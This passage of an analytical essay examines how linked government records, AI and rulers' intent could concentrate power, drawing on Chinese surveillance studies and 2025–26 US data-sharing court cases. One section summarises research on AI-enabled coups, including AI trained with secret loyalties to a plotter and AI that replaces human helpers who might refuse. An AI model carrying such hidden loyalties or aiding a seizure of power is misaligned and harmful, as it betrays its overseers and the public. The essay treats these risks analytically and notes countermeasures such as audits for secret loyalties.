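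Companies may also gain power inside government. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that firms such as the data company Palantir change the state itself as they move into health, tax and defence departments. On this view, even well-meaning governments may lose control of the AI systems they buy, so misuse by bad rulers is not the only concern. This is plausible when an agency can't replace its supplier, but one that can switch companies or run the software itself would keep more of its power.

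People would still be watched under a weak state. Tenants whom the emperor Justinian couldn't monitor were still watched by their landlord, Apion. Government agencies also buy data that companies have collected, so people could be legible to employers, lenders and officials at once, while the government struggled to control the companies. The state could then fail in both of the ways that Bullock and colleagues describe, by being overbearing towards Antoine and helpless against the firms that supply its records.

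Hammond thinks a government that saw AI as a threat to its authority would be tempted to impose a totalitarian crackdown. In that case, an unplanned weakening of the state could give its leaders a reason to seize control.

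## How much is explained by rulers who want control?

Leaders can have reason to seize control even when the state isn't weakening. Supporters of the capture account can therefore start from a familiar motive, without a theory of how small decisions add up. A ruler who fears losing power has an obvious use for a file on every opponent. Some of the worst misuses of records were also choices made by particular people. Somebody decided to map Amsterdam's Jews, and officials in Zhengzhou chose to turn bank customers' health codes red. A president can-in a single afternoon-order agencies to share their files, while courts and budgets may take decades to shift the balance of power.

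However, this motive is too old to explain a new change by itself. Many rulers wanted total control and never got it. On the stronger version of the account, AI removes the main obstacle, which was the number of people they needed.

### A coup with fewer helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think this could happen in an established democracy, and that the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

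Even a dictator today needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. According to Davidson and colleagues, advanced AI could weaken this check in several ways:

- *Open loyalty.* A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Nobody would be left to refuse an order.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone who helps to build an AI system could train it to serve them without other people knowing. The army or the government might then adopt it.
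- *Exclusive access.* A few people might control AI that is much better at planning and hacking than anything their opponents can use.

An invented example shows why the number of helpers matters so much. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that exposes it. The chance that nobody does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Real people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so refusals may come all at once or not at all, but a plotter with fewer helpers still has fewer people who could expose the plot.

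Machine-readable records could help such a group find likely opponents before they organize and keep watch on its remaining helpers. But the records are not essential, since a group with enough military power could take over a country without knowing where most people live. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about deliberate seizures of power in general than about legibility in particular.

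It is also an argument about what AI could do, so it isn't evidence of how much rulers' intent explains about the records governments have already built. The same technology could make a coup harder if developers trained their systems to refuse to help with one and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, but some of the people who would have to adopt them are the people they are meant to restrain.

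### Protests and cameras in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition and authoritarian rule strengthen each other in China, where the government openly wants control. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes this as a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and the government's spending on it drives innovation.

Beraja and colleagues used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. If rulers buy this technology to keep control, purchases should follow threats to their power, as they did here. A police force that bought cameras mainly to catch thieves would have had no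 reason to time its purchases around protests.

The economists also found that the purchases reduced later unrest. This is harder to establish, because a city that has just had a big protest may be calmer the next year whatever it buys. They therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on police budgets. Weather that would normally have brought more protests had less effect in places that had bought more facial recognition.

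The design deals with the most obvious objection, but the count of unrest comes from a database of news reports. If local governments that bought cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the decline might reflect less reporting rather than less unrest. The technology also didn't stop protests against COVID-19 restrictions from spreading to many Chinese cities in November 2022, after the period of the study.

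In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell who is hostile has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance by spending on public services. Better surveillance lets the dictator arrest the most determined opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that had not yet done so. Surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, and it reduced the provision of public goods.

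That result supports the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments treat people better when they need their cooperation. The support is weaker if officials first installed the systems where they expected trouble, since arrests might have risen there anyway. Both Chinese studies also use data from before language models became widely available, so they are better evidence about cameras and linked police files than about AI that can read letters.

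Later research has extended the findings to other countries and complicated those for China. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists behind the facial-recognition study, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their imports of AI from the United States showed no such pattern. This suggests that a wish for control affects who buys the technology as well as how governments use it.

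The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance still relies heavily on people. The Communist Party has branches in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, and the police run large networks of informers. In Pei's account, technology has made these helpers more effective, but the party still needs them. If he is right, China is good evidence that rulers buy AI for control, but not that they can already rule without other people's help.

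Beraja and colleagues found that firms with these police contracts went on to innovate more, including in products for commercial customers. Officials who bought cameras to stop protests didn't have to plan this effect. Their deliberate purchases still gave an advantage to companies that served the police, which is a selection pressure of the kind described earlier.

### Three waves of data-sharing in the United States

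In China, there is little dispute that the purpose is control. The United States is a harder test, because its government has given ordinary reasons for linking people's records and courts have examined some of those reasons.

*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) divides the events of 2025 and 2026 into three waves. In the first, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created on his first day back in office, gained access to agencies' databases. In the second, agencies shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In the third, the government tried to use linked data to remove people from voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo strongly oppose all three, and they work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents workers suing over DOGE's access. But even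 they call the process "chaotic", which suggests it was not a well-executed plan.

Many of the lawsuits concern the Privacy Act of 1974. Congress passed it after the McCarthy and Watergate eras, when officials had kept lists of enemies and spied on activists, and computers were making this easier. The Act generally stops an agency from disclosing a person's records without consent. An agency must also keep records secure and announce major changes in how it uses them so that the public can comment. The Act has exceptions, including one for an agency's own staff who need a record to do their work, so much depends on whether the person who saw the data needed to see it.

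#### DOGE and the personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers. In January 2025 it began giving DOGE staff access to these records. The government said DOGE was modernizing its systems as part of a wider campaign against waste and fraud.

Judge Denise Cote rejected that explanation on 20 October 2026, as FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports. Earlier modernization projects had not needed people's personal details, and the government could not explain why this one did. Cote also found no evidence that modernization was why OPM had given about twenty DOGE agents such broad access so quickly. According to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), OPM broke the Privacy Act's rules on both disclosure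 and security.

By then OPM had withdrawn the access and the temporary DOGE organization had closed, so the government argued that there was nothing left to decide. Cote disagreed, partly because OPM had tended to make improvements just in time for deadlines in the lawsuit. She postponed deciding on a remedy, including whether to grant the workers' request that the court order the deletion of any extracted data.

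DOGE had more success getting access to Social Security records. Unbreaking (2026), a briefing critical of the administration, reported in April that federal courts had allowed it. Another dispute continued in Maryland, where a judge had opened an inquiry into allegations that DOGE had ignored her orders to stay out of the same data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

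#### Tax records and immigration enforcement

People give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) an address so that it can tax them. Since Watergate, US law has let other agencies get that address only under strict conditions. An agency that wants it for a criminal investigation must, among other things, first supply an address for the person. This makes it hard to use tax files to search for people the agency can't find.

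In July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE's request for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The IRS checked that ICE had supplied an address, but its procedure accepted any five-digit or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postal code (Raymond, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, 2026). The IRS had released 47,289 records, about 3.7% of those requested, by the time a judge stopped it in November 2025. It later admitted sharing some people's information by mistake (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, 2026).

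An appeals court upheld the ban in September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure automated the review of millions of records without individual checks. The court called this a "far cry" from how such sharing is supposed to work, according to FedScoop. The government replied that the ban hindered law enforcement, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said it would keep using every lawful tool to find people with final removal orders.

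The law was not clear to every judge. In February, the same appeals court had declined to stop the sharing in a separate case brought by immigrant groups (Farrell, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Stop IRS From Sharing Data With DHS*).

#### Voter rolls

Congress created a system called SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain benefits. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how the system changed. For nearly forty years, an agency usually looked up one person at a time, using a number from immigration records. SAVE ordinarily had no information about people born in the United States.

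In March 2025 Trump ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. The new version of SAVE works like this:

1. A state uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers, for as many voters as it likes.
2. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own files.
3. The Social Security Administration returns the results, including whether its records show each person as a citizen. If the state supplied only part of someone's number, DHS receives the whole number and keeps it.
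4. SAVE either confirms that the voter is a citizen or asks the state for more information. If it still can't confirm citizenship, the state has to ask the voter for proof.

The main danger is that Social Security records can be out of date. One woman in Louisiana had become a citizen, but her file did not show it, so she would probably have had to prove her citizenship to stay registered.

A federal court struck down the new version in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy group and one of the plaintiffs, quotes the judge as writing that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens". On 25 September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the government use the system while the appeal continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

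The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) relies on a 1996 immigration law that bars any official from restricting the sharing of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. The majority thought this probably overrides the Privacy Act's limits. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that the 1996 law restrains officials who block sharing, whereas here another law blocks it.

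Separately, the Justice Department demanded complete voter rolls, including driver's licence and Social Security numbers, from 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states complied. Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*, reports that the department passed voters' data to DHS to run through SAVE, and that participating states agreed to remove ineligible voters within 45 days of being notified.

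The Justice Department sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for their voter rolls. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) counted final rulings in 26 of the 31 cases by mid-October, and judges had thrown out the vast majority. In the first seven suits, the department claimed that it needed the rolls to check that states were following election laws, but those laws give it limited enforcement powers. In the next 19, it relied on part of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which Congress had passed to help investigate the exclusion of Black voters. Trump had appointed eight of the 26 judges, and George W. Bush had appointed four.

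An appeals court had reached a similar conclusion about Michigan in June, as CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026) reports. On 9 October Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the national project, including the department's use of rolls that states had volunteered. She found that the policy had already removed citizens from the rolls. States could still use SAVE to check voters themselves.

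As December 2026 approached, these rulings left the government with one large new link between records that it could use, subject to the appeal. It had lost the main cases on personnel files, tax addresses and the national voter-roll project, though higher courts could still reverse those decisions too.

### Orders from the top and systems already in place

Each programme combined new orders with things that earlier governments had left behind.

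| | What needed a decision from the top | What was already there |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | An order creating DOGE, and OPM's decision to give its staff broad access | Central databases covering tens of millions of people |
| Tax addresses | An agreement between the IRS and ICE, and a procedure that accepted a meaningless number as an address | Up-to-date addresses, and software that could match them in bulk |
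| SAVE | An order to connect it to Social Security records and offer it for checking voters | A working system from 1986, Social Security numbers for nearly everyone, and a broad law from 1996 |
| Voter rolls | A demand to almost every state, followed by lawsuits | Computerized state lists that federal law already required |

The left-hand column is hard to explain by drift. An agency competing for budget might link files that help it report savings, but the IRS had little to gain from helping ICE. Helping may even have reduced tax revenue, since people who fear deportation have less reason to file a return. When an agency acts against its own interest soon after a new president takes office, the most likely reason is an instruction from above.

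Capture does not easily explain the right-hand column. Nobody in 1986 was preparing SAVE for a 2026 argument about voters, and most states computerized their rolls to run elections. Other data were for sale. Unbreaking reports that ICE also uses data from private brokers, and agencies had been buying such data for years.

Older safeguards also depended on people following them. According to training slides in Privacy Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026), a federal database normally has several checkpoints, but senior enough officials can bypass them if they are willing to take the risk. The slides add that the government is poor at tracking what its staff do, so it struggles to identify rule-breakers. These protections had always been weaker than they looked, so no recent leader had to dismantle them.

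The officials plainly meant to share the data, but the orders amounted to deliberate capture only if they also meant to take or keep power. Trump campaigned on deporting more people and cutting the federal government, and a president can break a privacy law to keep such promises without trying to entrench himself. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project calls efficiency a "smokescreen" for authoritarian aims, but the evidence about OPM shows only that the modernization explanation was poor. The officials could have had several other motives, including impatience.

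The voter-roll project is the most serious candidate for an attempt at control, because it could affect who gets to vote the government out. One judge accused the Justice Department of hiding its true motives. Another cited officials' public statements as evidence that they wanted a national voter database, possibly for use in future elections. The administration also moved from offering SAVE to insisting on it. CREW's *The Trump admin wants to put your private data in one place* describes a March 2026 order that would require states to use the system, though the group is a critic and has helped represent plaintiffs in the SAVE case.

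The government says it wants to stop noncitizens from voting illegally. An official who sincerely believed that many noncitizens vote might have done much the same as one who wanted control. But the sincere official would treat mistakes differently, because they would want to keep eligible citizens on the rolls. Sooknanan found that the department had not properly considered the risk of misidentifying citizens. This counts against the department, but carelessness would also explain it. A decision to check some states or groups more aggressively because of how they vote would be stronger evidence of a desire for control.

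AI also played a limited part. The court rulings mostly describe ordinary database matching, which governments could have done decades ago. Searching for 1.28 million addresses, for example, doesn't require a language model. The cases are therefore better evidence of how leaders use linked records than of what AI adds.

### Who refused?

If rulers need helpers, the evidence includes what happened to those who refused. Refusals mattered a great deal in the voter-roll cases. States that objected kept their records while courts considered the demands, and the Unbreaking briefing noted in April that no court had yet forced an unwilling state to hand over its unredacted rolls.

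Refusal inside the federal government seems to have achieved less. A privacy officer at the Justice Department resigned while the department was preparing to share voter data with DHS, according to OPB's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026). The department still shared the data. An agency can replace an official who resigns, whereas a state government has its own lawyers and its own copy of the records.

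Technology suppliers can also refuse. The best-known case is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, which news organizations reported in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government could already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

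The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and objected to a contractor deciding how the military could use its tools. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon's objection does not show that it was planning to spy on Americans, because a government could reasonably object to a supplier's veto even over things it never intends to do. But the dispute was about what "lawful" allows. If an agency may legally buy location data on millions of people, a promise to obey the law still lets it use AI to analyze that data. Amodei's exclusion would have barred this use, which Congress had left legal.

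A supplier's refusal also limits a government less when other suppliers are available. When the Pentagon can turn to another company, the main effect of the refusal may be to make the request public. That is still useful, because voters and legislators can't respond to a use they have never heard of.

### Drift builds the means and intent uses them

The American record suggests that rulers who want control are only part of the explanation. Governments build databases for ordinary reasons, and AI reduces the work of reading them. A later leader who wants more control then already has most of what is needed. The wartime uses of the Dutch register and the American census followed the same pattern. A ratchet would make it more common, because each new leader would inherit more records than the last.

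The risk of the mixed account is that it can explain any outcome. If a government links its files and nobody misuses them, a defender can say that a leader who would misuse them hasn't come along yet, and if a leader does misuse them, the defender can count that as confirmation. The mixed account is worth holding only if it rules out something that the simpler accounts allow.

It does so by claiming that records and intent are much more harmful together than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose researchers could score how much influence citizens lose over ten years on a scale from 0 to 100. These invented figures show what each account would predict for four kinds of country:

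| | Emergent account | Capture account | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few linked records, no leader seeking control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many linked records, no leader seeking control | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Few linked records, leader seeking control | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Many linked records, leader seeking control | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The extra harm from combining records and intent is the last figure in a column, minus the two above it, plus the first. For the mixed account this is 40 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 30, and for the other two it is zero. It would also be zero if records and intent each did 20 points of harm separately and 40 together. A high figure in the bottom row is therefore not enough to support the mixed account, and researchers would need to compare all four kinds of country.

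Researchers would also have to identify leaders who seek control using only evidence from before the records were linked, such as election promises, early orders and attacks on courts. If they judged leaders by what happened afterwards, every misuse would count as proof of intent. The records should also date from before those leaders took office, because a leader who builds a database to control people fits the capture account.

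Events within the United States offer a rough version of this comparison. The same administration wanted personnel files held by one federal agency and voter rolls held separately by the states. DOGE staff began to get the personnel files within weeks, and Cote's final ruling against that access came about 21 months later. For the voter rolls, the administration had to make many separate demands, and most of the states that refused won in court. The results thus differed greatly depending on what data earlier governments had put in one place. That favours the mixed account over pure capture, though the law also gave the federal government less authority over the states' lists than over its own files.

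China's facial-recognition cameras are evidence against the mixed account, in which rulers seeking control use systems built for other purposes. Local governments there bought the technology after protests, so their desire for control explains why they acquired it as well as how they used it. The health codes in Zhengzhou fit the account better, because officials repurposed an existing system. The mixed account therefore doesn't hold in general, even within one country. It could still describe most cases in democracies, where a leader who openly built a system to track opponents would face more resistance.

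SAVE will eventually provide another test. If the courts uphold the new version, a later president with no interest in Trump's aims will have to decide whether to keep it. If capture were the whole explanation, we would expect that president to disconnect the Social Security records. If the mixed account is right, election officials will by then rely on the checks, the link will seem too useful to remove, and DHS will still hold the Social Security numbers it collected.
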